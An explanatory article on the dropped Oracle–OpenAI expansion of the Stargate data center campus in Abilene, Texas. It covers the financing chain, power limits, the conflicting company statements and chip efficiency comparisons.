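# The dropped Oracle–OpenAI data center expansion in Abilene, Texas (March 2026)

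## What was the Abilene data center, and who was paying for it?

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight data center buildings where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs its AI models. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle, a database and cloud company, which leases the buildings from investors who borrowed most of the money to build them. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the site, and some commentators took the report as an early sign that the AI spending boom was failing.

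### Size, power and cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that stand close together, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The Abilene site uses graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts or gigawatts (1 gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. As Goldman (2025) explained in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, a figure in gigawatts is therefore shorthand for how much computing the site can deliver. One gigawatt would supply nearly a million homes.

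A data center's power figure can mean either total site power, which includes cooling and lighting, or IT load, which is only the power that reaches the computers. Companies do not always say which one they are quoting. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the IT load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The ratio is higher at Abilene, where the campus has about 1.2 gigawatts in total and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives an IT load of 824 megawatts, or 103 megawatts per building.

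Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically requires $44 billion of capex per gigawatt of IT load, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and labor. In Abilene, one company pays for the hardware and a different group pays for the buildings.

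### Stargate and the eight buildings

OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025, with President Trump beside them. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI data centers for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX were to supply the initial equity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI later stated the goal as 10 gigawatts of capacity.

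By July of that year OpenAI was using the name "Stargate" more loosely, for an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that included its separate partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The name now covered several deals, each with its own builders and lenders, so trouble in one would not necessarily affect the others.

Crusoe, a developer of AI data centers, broke ground on the Abilene campus in June 2024, seven months before Stargate was announced at the White House. Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, recounts that before OpenAI was involved, Elon Musk's xAI had been in talks with Oracle over the site but left to build its own data center faster. Microsoft then chose not to take on the lease. Siegler also quotes a May 2025 Financial Times report that Stargate, the company, had not invested in the site, so at that point others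 were paying for all of the construction at the $500 billion program's flagship.

Crusoe started with two buildings. In March 2025 it announced that work had begun on six more, which would bring the campus to about 4 million square feet and 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). Crusoe designed each building to hold up to 50,000 GB200 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the eight buildings of the base campus could hold up to 400,000.

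Construction ran late but never stopped. According to Epoch AI's timeline, which is based on satellite images, permits and company statements, the first building was in full operation in September 2025 and the second in December. Those two, with a combined IT load of 206 megawatts, were still the only ones running when Bloomberg published its report. In April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings in operation, but it revised its timeline after Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around the beginning of November.

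### The chain of contracts

The energy company Lancium owns the site and is its master developer, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), the city's economic development body. Lancium built a 200-megawatt substation there, started on a second one of 1 gigawatt, and leased part of the land to Crusoe. Under this ground lease, which Norton Rose Fulbright (2024) negotiated as Crusoe's law firm, Crusoe rents the land and puts its own buildings on it. In October 2025, Lancium borrowed $600 million through a deal arranged by the bank Santander, partly to support the Abilene campus, as Wilson (2025) reported in *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development*. The investment firm Blackstone backs Lancium, and Nvidia has done so since 2026, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026).

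Crusoe needed outside money to pay for the buildings. In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first two with Blue Owl Capital, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a smaller firm that invests in data centers. The project was "build-to-suit", meaning that Crusoe designed it for a tenant who had already signed. The tenant was Oracle, which Crusoe identified only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company, "hyperscale" meaning that it runs cloud data centers at the largest scale. In May 2025, the same partners announced the second phase, which Crusoe (2025) described as part of a $15 billion venture covering the whole campus. The six additional buildings accounted for $11.6 billion of that, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI’s Stargate DC in Texas*.

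Nearly two thirds of the $15 billion was debt. JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion for the first phase in January 2025, in a deal arranged by the real estate adviser Newmark (2025). Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025) reported that a group of lenders led by JPMorgan provided $7.1 billion for the second phase four months later. The Information reported that this loan left the project fully funded. The two loans total $9.4 billion, though the Financial Times put the debt at $9.6 billion and reported about $5 billion in cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl.

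Whether $15 billion was a lot for eight buildings without chips depends on whether one counts total power or only the IT load. For 1.2 gigawatts of total power, it comes to $12.5 billion per gigawatt, not far above the $9 billion to $11 billion that Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives as typical for an empty building with power. For the IT load alone, it comes to about $18 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, has put the company's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas-fired power plants, and Abilene has such a plant on site.

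Oracle agreed to lease the buildings for 15 years and to equip them. The Financial Times reported that this meant buying about 400,000 GB200 chips for about $40 billion, or $100,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the entire campus, including the buildings. Both figures are rough, since the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and Epoch AI used a cost model. The hardware costs more than the buildings according to both sources.

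OpenAI rents the computing from Oracle for cash-flow reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in Abilene in September 2025 that chips are "a humongous percentage of the capex" and hard to pay for up front, because revenue arrives over the months in which customers use them. He was praising a separate financing deal with Nvidia, but the problem is the same. The best-known figure for what OpenAI would pay is for the wider agreement with Oracle described below, not for these eight buildings. Siegler guessed that OpenAI would pay its rent mainly with SoftBank's money.

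Payments pass down this chain from OpenAI to Lancium, so if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the loss first. It would still owe rent for the rest of the 15 years and own several hundred thousand chips that it had bought for one customer. It could rent the chips to somebody else, but probably for less, since they lose value as Nvidia releases better ones.

If Oracle stopped paying its rent, the owners would normally lose their entire $5 billion before JPMorgan and the other lenders lost anything. The lenders could look for a new tenant, and eight powered buildings would be fairly valuable while AI companies are short of space. Lancium would lose its ground rent if the joint venture failed, but it would keep the land and the substations. The leases are private, and guarantees in them could change who bears some of these losses.

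The lenders were therefore relying on Oracle's promise to pay. Crusoe was founded only in 2018, and OpenAI owes its rent to Oracle, not the buildings' owners. Each additional building Oracle leased for OpenAI would make another loan depend on Oracle's payments, at a time when Oracle was already borrowing heavily.

### The 4.5-gigawatt agreement and the "potential" expansion

In July 2025, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement between the two companies to develop 4.5 gigawatts of "additional" capacity in the United States, a much larger project than the base campus. Together with Abilene, this would bring the total to over 5 gigawatts and more than 2 million chips.

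OpenAI gave no price at that point. The reported figure was $30 billion a year, as in ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*. Two months later OpenAI described the agreement as "a partnership that exceeds $300 billion between the two companies" over five years, which averages more than $60 billion a year, more than double the earlier figure. The phrase doesn't specify who pays whom, and OpenAI did not reconcile it with the earlier figure. The upfront cost is clearer. At Epoch AI's typical costs, building and equipping 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $200 billion if the figure means IT load, and about $135 billion if it means total power. Oracle and its developers would have to provide most of that before OpenAI's rent began to cover it.

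The expansion became public on 23 September 2025, when the companies brought journalists and politicians to Abilene. OpenAI (2025) announced five new Stargate sites that day. Oracle would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas (just across the county line from Abilene); Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and the Midwest (later revealed to be Wisconsin). SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI mentioned the Abilene expansion only in passing, separately from the five sites, as "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the flagship site.

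Goldman's report of the same day left out the word "potential", describing an expansion on another site "which will draw 600 megawatts". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the program's American sites from the following April, describes an abandoned plan to take Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, which implies an expansion of 900 megawatts rather than 600.

Later coverage often confused the expansion with the base campus and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement, although their status differed greatly in September 2025. The base campus had a tenant on a 15-year lease, $15 billion of funding and one building in operation. The 4.5-gigawatt agreement was a deal between Oracle and OpenAI for capacity at several sites. OpenAI now described it as "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, having left out "up to" in July. The expansion had no announced lease, loan or opening date. Oracle's fact sheet for the event, Oracle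 (2025), gave a completion estimate for the eight buildings and a delivery date for the first one in Shackelford County, but included the expansion only in a combined jobs forecast.

The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 600 megawatts counted toward the 4.5 gigawatts, because OpenAI and Oracle described the same total differently. OpenAI wrote that the three new Oracle sites combined with the expansion "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts". In Oracle's fact sheet, the total of "over 5.5 gigawatts" also includes Abilene itself. The fact sheet is headed "Confidential – Oracle Internal" but is posted on the website of Jodey Arrington, a Texas congressman. If the base campus is 1.2 gigawatts, the two versions work out as follows.

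| Capacity in gigawatts | OpenAI's wording | Oracle's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three new Oracle sites | over 4.9 | over 3.7 |
| Expansion | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Base campus | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two SoftBank sites | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | over 8.2 | over 7.0 |

Most likely, Oracle had the count right and OpenAI worded its sentence carelessly. OpenAI's total for Stargate that day was "nearly 7 gigawatts", including some projects with CoreWeave. OpenAI's wording about the Oracle sites gives a figure more than a gigawatt above that, while Oracle's version gives one slightly above it with the expansion and slightly below it without. Oracle's version also puts the new sites and the expansion together at a bit over 4.3 gigawatts, which is consistent with an agreement for up to 4.5.

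This is not certain, because neither company said whether its figures were for total power or IT load. In April 2026 Epoch AI put the three new Oracle sites at 2.0, 2.2 and 1.3 gigawatts of total power. These add up to 5.5 gigawatts without Abilene, so either the plans had grown or some of the September figures were for IT load.

By Oracle's count, the expansion was about 13% of the 4.5-gigawatt agreement, so the partners would need to find that capacity elsewhere to reach the full amount. But according to OpenAI's wording, the three new sites already exceeded 4.5 gigawatts without the expansion, so the partners could drop it and still meet the agreement.

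## What did Bloomberg report on 6 March 2026, and what was confirmed?

On Friday 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had given up on expanding the Abilene site. An OpenAI executive confirmed this after the story came out. Two days later Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". It did not say that the expansion was still going ahead, either then or in a second post on 10 March, though some readers inferred this from the first post.

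### The Bloomberg story

Traders saw the news within minutes. The alert in Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL)-OpenAI talks to lease stargate expansion site broke down, Bloomberg reports* (2026) is timestamped 20:11, apparently London time, or 3:11 p.m. in New York. By 7:11 that evening, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) was already on its second update. Its headline referred only to ending plans to expand. The word "unravel", later attached to the episode, came from a commentator.

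Brody Ford, Ed Ludlow and Dina Bass wrote the story and attributed its main claims to "people familiar with the matter" who wanted to stay anonymous because the talks were private. Insurance Journal (2026) republished the full text. According to these people, Oracle and OpenAI had decided against "tentative plans" to rent much more space at the Abilene campus. Because the plans were tentative, there was no signed lease to cancel. The two companies and Crusoe, the site's developer, had been discussing since the middle of 2025 whether to expand the campus from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0. Financing and OpenAI's frequently changing demand forecasts complicated the talks, which eventually failed. Crusoe was now looking for another tenant, and Meta was considering the space with Nvidia's help.

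Bloomberg's sources also said that reliability problems at the buildings Oracle already leased had strained its relations with Crusoe. In one case earlier in the year, winter weather had affected some of the liquid cooling machinery and taken buildings offline for days. Both companies told Bloomberg that their relationship was strong, but neither quoted statement mentioned the expansion. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment and Nvidia did not respond, so at the time of publication the central claim rested entirely on anonymous sources.

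Bloomberg reported that construction of the base campus was continuing and that Oracle was rapidly filling its buildings with servers. It also said the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track, with further projects such as one near Detroit. The base campus and the agreement totaled about 5.7 gigawatts. Even by the larger published figure, the dropped expansion was equal to about a seventh of what Oracle was still building for OpenAI.

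Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that OpenAI's "massive Stargate data center" was canceled, but the article explained that the companies had shelved only an expansion and that their wider partnership was unchanged.

### The responses, from 6 to 10 March

A separate source told Reuters that Friday that one of the other campuses under construction would now provide the 600 megawatts (Babu and Singh, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*). A source also told CNBC that existing plans were on track. Neither account contradicted Bloomberg's, and the Reuters source in effect confirmed that the capacity was moving out of Abilene.

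OpenAI had declined to comment before publication. After the story appeared, Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that OpenAI had considered expanding the site further but had decided to put the capacity "in other locations". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* adds that Katti cited more than half a dozen sites under development across several states.

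Katti's post is the best evidence that the expansion had been dropped, since it came from the named executive responsible for OpenAI's data centers. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) three weeks later treated the post as OpenAI's confirmation. The post does not establish why the plan was dropped. Katti described a choice by OpenAI and did not mention financing, whereas Bloomberg's sources described negotiations that collapsed. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI walked away from slow negotiations and chose to go elsewhere.

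Oracle replied in a post on Sunday 8 March, US time. *Flagship Stargate Data Center Campus Expansion in Texas is Questioned* (Funderburk, 2026) puts the post "late Sunday evening", while *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates it 9 March. The dates differ because late Sunday evening in Texas, where Funderburk's publication has its offices, was already Monday in London.

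SocialPruf, a site that tracks accounts on X, has the full wording of Oracle's statement. Oracle called recent media activity about Abilene "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", with two buildings fully operational and the rest of the campus on track. It also said that it had "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW" for OpenAI and that it continuously evaluated sites around the world.

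Ludlow replied on X shortly afterwards that Oracle and OpenAI "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease", but that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. Tom's Hardware called this a correction, which is misleading because Bloomberg was standing by its report. Ludlow introduced the passage with "From our story", and the story had made both points.

Oracle posted again early on Tuesday 10 March, hours before it published its quarterly results. It complained of "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated". It said its buildings could take several generations of hardware from different vendors, and compared an upgrade to putting a new refrigerator in an existing house. It also said that Abilene was on schedule with 200 megawatts operational, and that any claim of delay to the site's planned capacity was inaccurate.

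The new material about hardware was probably a response to CNBC more than to Bloomberg. CNBC had reported on Monday that OpenAI hoped to have Nvidia's next generation of chips in larger clusters elsewhere by the time the extra Abilene capacity was ready (Malik, 2026, *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, a fake screenshot of a LinkedIn post, supposedly by an insider named "Michael Su", was also circulating as confirmation of the cancellation.

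### What Oracle denied

Oracle's posts clearly contradicted only one claim in Bloomberg's story, that relations with Crusoe were strained. Most of what else Oracle wrote was compatible with the story. Oracle wrote that it was still building the base campus, as Bloomberg had reported. It also wrote that it had leased all the space for the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. If so, it no longer needed the Abilene expansion to meet that commitment, which fits with a decision to drop it.

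Oracle did not say that it still intended to lease the expansion, or that it had never negotiated over one. It also did not mention financing, the winter outage, or Meta's interest in the space. It came closest to the subject in the line about evaluating sites, which would be true of almost any cloud company. Tom's Hardware made the same observation at the time, and suggested that a shareholder lawsuit over Oracle's disclosures helped explain why the company reacted so strongly to coverage it could have ignored.

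Oracle could easily have said if Bloomberg was wrong about the lease, but it posted twice in three days without doing so, which is fairly good evidence that the report was right. Oracle's denial may still have been accurate, because "recent media activity" is vague enough to refer only to the weekend coverage that wrongly said the data center had been canceled. Katti reposted the denial, according to Funderburk, and so presumably saw no conflict between it and the statement that OpenAI had taken the capacity elsewhere.

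Oracle's wording still misled people. Capacity, a trade publication, presented the first post as Oracle disputing the claim that it had shelved the expansion. After the second post, Malik told investors that Oracle had "clarified" that the expansion "remained on track", but Oracle had written that about the base campus. The same article placed the whole 4.5-gigawatt agreement at Abilene, which would have made the site several times larger than anyone had proposed.

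Oracle's claim that nothing was late has not held up well, at least against Crusoe's public target of mid-2026. On 24 March, Epoch AI judged that the third and fourth buildings looked complete but were not yet fully operational, and noted that a regulatory filing had listed the fourth as due by then. The Associated Press was by that point giving the end of 2026 as the completion date for the remaining six. In late November, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) still described the campus as "nearly complete". Oracle may have meant that it was on schedule under its leases, which are private.

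Oracle responded similarly in November, when investors doubted that it could pay for its OpenAI contract. It announced that the contract was fully funded and that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It was more specific then about which claim it was rejecting.

### Who walked away first?

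In Bloomberg's account, Oracle and OpenAI abandoned the plan together. But a few days later, Anissa Gardizy of The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had declined the extra space several weeks before the Bloomberg story. Oracle still planned to expand the site for a different AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, and gave up only "last weekend".

The article is undated, so it is unclear which weekend Gardizy meant. If it was 7 and 8 March, Oracle made its decision after Bloomberg had reported it. The previous weekend, 28 February and 1 March, seems more likely, because by Friday 6 March Bloomberg's sources were already describing a deposit Nvidia had paid to Crusoe and Nvidia's efforts to bring in Meta. Crusoe would have had less reason to consider another tenant while Oracle still planned to take the space. This is only an inference, though, because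 developers often talk to a second tenant before the first has left.

The order of events affects what can be concluded about Oracle. In Bloomberg's version, a single negotiation failed, partly because OpenAI's needs changed. If Gardizy's source was right, Oracle still wanted the space after losing OpenAI as its intended user, so something besides OpenAI's needs must have made Oracle give up later, such as the other customer's terms, the financing or the site itself. Gardizy's account relies on one anonymous person, and neither company has confirmed it. It is compatible with Katti's post, in which Katti spoke only for OpenAI.

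Funderburk suggested that Bloomberg might have been reporting old news, because Industrial Info Resources, the market research firm that publishes Funderburk's articles, had listed two planned Abilene buildings as canceled in September 2025. This is unlikely, because Oracle and OpenAI publicly announced the potential expansion that same month, and two buildings are too few to account for it. The eight buildings in the base campus average 150 megawatts each, so two more like them would need about 300 megawatts, half the smallest figure given for the expansion.

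### Why reports gave both 600 and 800 megawatts

The 600-megawatt figure for the expansion comes from the September 2025 announcement, and Reuters repeated it when it followed up Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg's sources instead described growth from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0, an increase of about 800 megawatts. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in the project finance trade press, used the 800-megawatt figure and expected the site to reach 2 gigawatts anyway with another tenant.

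The two numbers may well describe the same buildings. As with the other Stargate figures, it is unclear whether the companies were counting total power or only the IT load. An IT load of 600 megawatts would need roughly 780 megawatts in total at the industry's typical ratio of 1.3. The simplest explanation is that the plan grew between September and March, or that "about 2.0" was a loose figure.

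The number of buildings supports the same conclusion. The Decoder reported that Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings. Six like the existing ones would have an IT load of about 620 megawatts and draw about 900 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 gigawatts for the abandoned plan also implies an expansion of about 900 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects a similar IT load, 672 megawatts, for what is now a Microsoft data center on the same land.

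This would mean that the companies' September total mixed two measures, counting the IT load for the expansion but the full 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene. That would be sloppy, but consistent with the rest of that announcement. Neither Oracle nor OpenAI has explained the difference.

### Confirmed, anonymous and disputed claims

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not use the Abilene expansion | Confirmed | Katti's post; Microsoft now has the site |
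| Oracle dropped the expansion lease | Confirmed in effect | Anonymous sources and Ludlow; Oracle never addressed it, but Microsoft now has the site |
| The base campus and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement went ahead | Confirmed | Oracle's posts; Bloomberg reported the same |
| Financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts complicated the talks | Anonymous sources | Insurance Journal's copy of the Bloomberg story |
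| Winter weather put buildings out of action for days | Anonymous sources | The same story; Oracle's posts do not mention it |
| OpenAI declined first, and Oracle then planned to expand for another customer | One anonymous source for Oracle's plan | The Information |
| Oracle's relations with Crusoe were strained | Disputed | Anonymous sources against statements by both companies |
| The base campus was on schedule in March | Disputed | Oracle's posts against Epoch AI's timeline and the missed mid-2026 target |

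## Why did the expansion fall through?

Neither company has publicly explained why the talks failed, so the explanations come from reporters, who mostly cite anonymous sources. They have blamed the financing, OpenAI's changing forecasts, a long wait for electricity during which better chips would come out, and a winter failure of the cooling system. Several of these could be true. Financing is the worrying explanation for anyone judging the AI boom by what happened in Abilene. A customer can prefer another site for many reasons, but if lenders were turning away a company as large as Oracle, money for AI data centers may have been running short.

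### Financing

Bloomberg's sources said financing had complicated the negotiations. The full text in Insurance Journal gives no loan size, interest rate or lender's name, and doesn't specify whether Crusoe or Oracle was having trouble raising money.

Oracle and Crusoe would both have needed a lot of money for the expansion. If it had been financed like the base campus, Crusoe would have borrowed against Oracle's rent to construct the buildings, and Oracle would have bought the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data center now under construction for Microsoft on the same land will cost $25.5 billion. If the expansion had cost about the same, and hardware had made up the usual two thirds or so, Oracle would have needed about $17 billion, and Crusoe and its partners would have needed the rest.

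Doubts about Oracle's credit would have made all of this more expensive. Crusoe's lenders would charge more interest, Crusoe would ask for a higher rent to cover it, and Oracle would either pass the increase on to OpenAI or accept a thinner profit. These added costs can end a deal even if no lender refuses to fund it.

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that banks including JPMorgan were struggling to sell billions of dollars of loans for data centers leased by Oracle, because buyers had reached their limits on how much they could risk on one company. According to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*, which summarized the report, some lenders then avoided projects where Oracle would be the tenant, which pushed developers like Crusoe to partner with Microsoft instead. Crusoe had announced that switch in Abilene a few weeks earlier, so the Journal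 was presumably describing the Abilene expansion.

This is the most specific evidence that financing mattered, because it connects the lenders' reluctance to a named developer and to the change of tenant. But it came from anonymous sources and appeared after the Microsoft deal was public, when it was easy to attribute that deal to Oracle's problems. Oracle maintained that its projects were on schedule and its funding sources were diversified.

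The worries about Oracle began before the expansion fell through. In early December 2025, while the three companies were still discussing the expansion, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI's Borrowing Binge* (2025) reported that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen to its highest since the global financial crisis.

Lenders had not stopped financing Oracle's data centers altogether, however. A month after the Abilene news, Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026) described talks between the bond manager Pimco and Bank of America about financing a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where Oracle would also serve OpenAI. That deal was probably larger than the loan Crusoe would have needed in Abilene. If Pimco was willing to consider it, Crusoe could probably have found a lender for the expansion at some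 price.

The two reports are compatible if lenders could still finance some data centers for Oracle, but not all the ones it might want to lease. Oracle would then have had good reason to save that financing for sites it needed under the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. The expansion was optional, especially if Oracle had already leased the full 4.5 gigawatts elsewhere, as it said in its first post about the coverage.

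### OpenAI's changing forecasts

Bloomberg's sources also blamed OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting". A data center developer needs a tenant to commit to a fixed amount of capacity for many years, since the size of the buildings, the power equipment and the loan all depend on it. If the tenant later changes its estimate, the developer may have to redo the plans and go back to the lenders. In Abilene, OpenAI's estimates also had to go through Oracle, because Oracle was to sign the lease.

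There are some public signs of this. The companies had announced only a "potential" expansion, and the figures for its size may vary partly because plans changed. Anissa Gardizy, who covered the talks for The Information, wrote in February 2026 that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe".

Bloomberg did not report whether the forecasts were rising or falling, which matters a great deal for what the episode implies about demand. If OpenAI had needed less computing than it expected, it should have reduced its total, but there is no sign that it did so in March. Both Katti and the source who spoke to Babu and Singh described the capacity as moving elsewhere. In The Information, Gardizy wrote that "the short answer is no" to the question of whether the news meant demand for AI computing was cooling.

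So the forecasts probably changed in timing, location or type of chip, not in the total amount. Changing forecasts would explain slow, irritating negotiations, but not why OpenAI's needs stopped matching this site.

### The wait for power

One explanation is that the expansion would not have had electricity for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell. The Decoder credits this explanation to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's story mentions neither the power supply nor Rubin. Tom's Hardware credits The Information, which is more likely to be the source because Gardizy's 9 March newsletter was headlined "The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene". CNBC partly supports the explanation, reporting that OpenAI wanted newer chips in larger clusters elsewhere.

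The wait is easy to believe, because Lancium's two substations have a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and the eight buildings of the base campus need about that much. The campus also has a 350-megawatt gas plant, but that would have been too small for the expansion. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Oracle has described the plant as a backup for grid power.

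Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) pointed out that the expansion would have required either new substations and large transformers or a substantial on-site power plant with its own fuel supply. Argus Media mistakenly placed the entire 4.5-gigawatt agreement at Abilene, but its point about equipment holds even for 600 megawatts.

Abilene also lies outside the populous triangle between Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, in an area where the grid is less developed. Many other developers in Texas want new grid connections. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, forecasts that demand will reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, up from a peak of 87 gigawatts in the summer of 2025. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, expects only about a fifth of the headline numbers to materialize, but utilities have to plan for projects before they know which ones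 will be built.

Crusoe chose to build a power plant, and O'Brien reported that the one attached to Microsoft's project will be able to generate 900 megawatts. The first building is not expected until mid-2027, according to Day's *Microsoft will lease Crusoe's 900 MW data center in Abilene, Texas*. Epoch AI, relying on completion dates in regulatory filings, puts it in September 2027 and the second building in November.

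These dates are 15 to 20 months after Bloomberg's story, so the reported wait of roughly a year was, if anything, too short. Some of the difference may come from the change of tenant, and a building needs more than electricity before it can open. Still, OpenAI had good reason to expect the expansion's computing capacity to arrive late.

It is less clear that Abilene was unusually late. In November 2025, Gardizy reported that data center builders had told her many gigawatt-size facilities were behind schedule. OpenAI could expect delays at its other sites too, so a year's wait would count against Abilene only if the alternatives were faster or better.

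### What newer chips get out of a megawatt

At a site with a fixed power supply, the amount of computing a company gets depends on how much work its chips do per megawatt. The company can't make up for older chips by running more of them, as it could if electricity were plentiful. If it installs a less efficient generation, those chips use power that could have run better ones for as long as they stay in place.

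Epoch AI measures computing in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, in 8-bit arithmetic. It projects that Microsoft's site will have about 1.48 million of these units, using Rubin chips with an IT load of 672 megawatts, or about 2,200 units per megawatt.

Crusoe puts the base campus at up to 400,000 Blackwell chips. By Nvidia's specifications, each has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they would provide about 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,200 per megawatt of the campus's 824-megawatt IT load.

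| | Base campus (Blackwell) | Microsoft's site (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 824 megawatts | 672 megawatts |
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | about 1.0 million | about 1.48 million |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,200 | about 2,200 |

Rubin therefore delivers about 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt. With Blackwell chips, the 672 megawatts at Microsoft's site would provide only about 820,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching 1.48 million with Blackwell would take about 1,200 megawatts. The difference of more than 500 megawatts is nearly as large as the announced size of the expansion.

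Rubin should also make computing cheaper, though this is harder to show. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two sites both come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT load, which would mean a given amount of computing costs over 40% less with Rubin. But these figures are so close that Epoch probably applied the same cost assumptions to both sites, and Nvidia may charge enough for Rubin to keep some of the saving.

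Tom's Hardware reported much larger gains at the time. It wrote that Rubin cuts the cost per token (a word fragment that language models process) to a tenth, runs finished models five times as fast, and needs a quarter as many chips to train some kinds of model. These are Nvidia's own figures, and the company picks comparisons that flatter its new product. Some are also per chip, which overstates the gain at a site with limited power, because a Rubin chip draws more electricity than a Blackwell chip.

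The estimate of 1.8 times, by contrast, is probably too low. It also relies on Nvidia's specifications, but it counts only peak speed at one kind of arithmetic and leaves out improvements in memory and networking that may matter more when chips are used to answer users' questions. The real advantage for OpenAI was probably between the two estimates. Even an advantage of 1.8 times would make 600 megawatts of new Blackwell capacity a poor purchase for 2027.

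### Why old chips can't be the whole reason

Tom's Hardware correctly concluded that it made no commercial sense for OpenAI to fill the expansion with Blackwell chips when the power would only arrive after their successor, Rubin, had shipped. But OpenAI could have ordered Rubin chips for Abilene instead. Microsoft's site is on the same land, has the same developer and also had to wait for power. Epoch AI expects it to open with Rubin chips, which the late opening makes possible.

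Companies also can't always wait for the next generation of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia plans to replace Rubin with an "Ultra" version in 2027 and to release another generation, Feynman, in 2028. Microsoft took the site even though its chips could be out of date within months of being switched on.

The chip explanation could still work if the expansion plan had somehow been fixed around Blackwell. The Decoder suggests this by contrasting an expansion of "the current Blackwell generation" with Rubin chips at a different data center. Microsoft is getting two buildings rather than the six Oracle reportedly pushed OpenAI to take, but Epoch AI gives each an IT load of 336 megawatts, more than three times that of a building in the base campus. If the six buildings were meant to be copies of the existing ones, the site has been redesigned.

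However, a redesign would have been fairly cheap at that stage. According to Epoch AI's timeline, land clearing began in November 2025 and was still going on in mid-January 2026. OpenAI declined the space a few weeks later, when there were probably no buildings there to alter. Oracle also wrote on 10 March that its buildings could take several generations of hardware. The claim was part of a defensive public statement, but if it was even roughly true, a design meant for Blackwell was not much of an obstacle.

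Timing is a better argument. OpenAI may have wanted Rubin chips sooner than Abilene could run them, and it seems to be getting them sooner elsewhere. On 23 November 2026, Oracle announced that the handover of Rubin racks at its campus in Shackelford County was on track for "the coming weeks". That handover would come at least six months before the first of Microsoft's buildings is due. The racks will not be fully operational at handover, so the gap is somewhat smaller than that.

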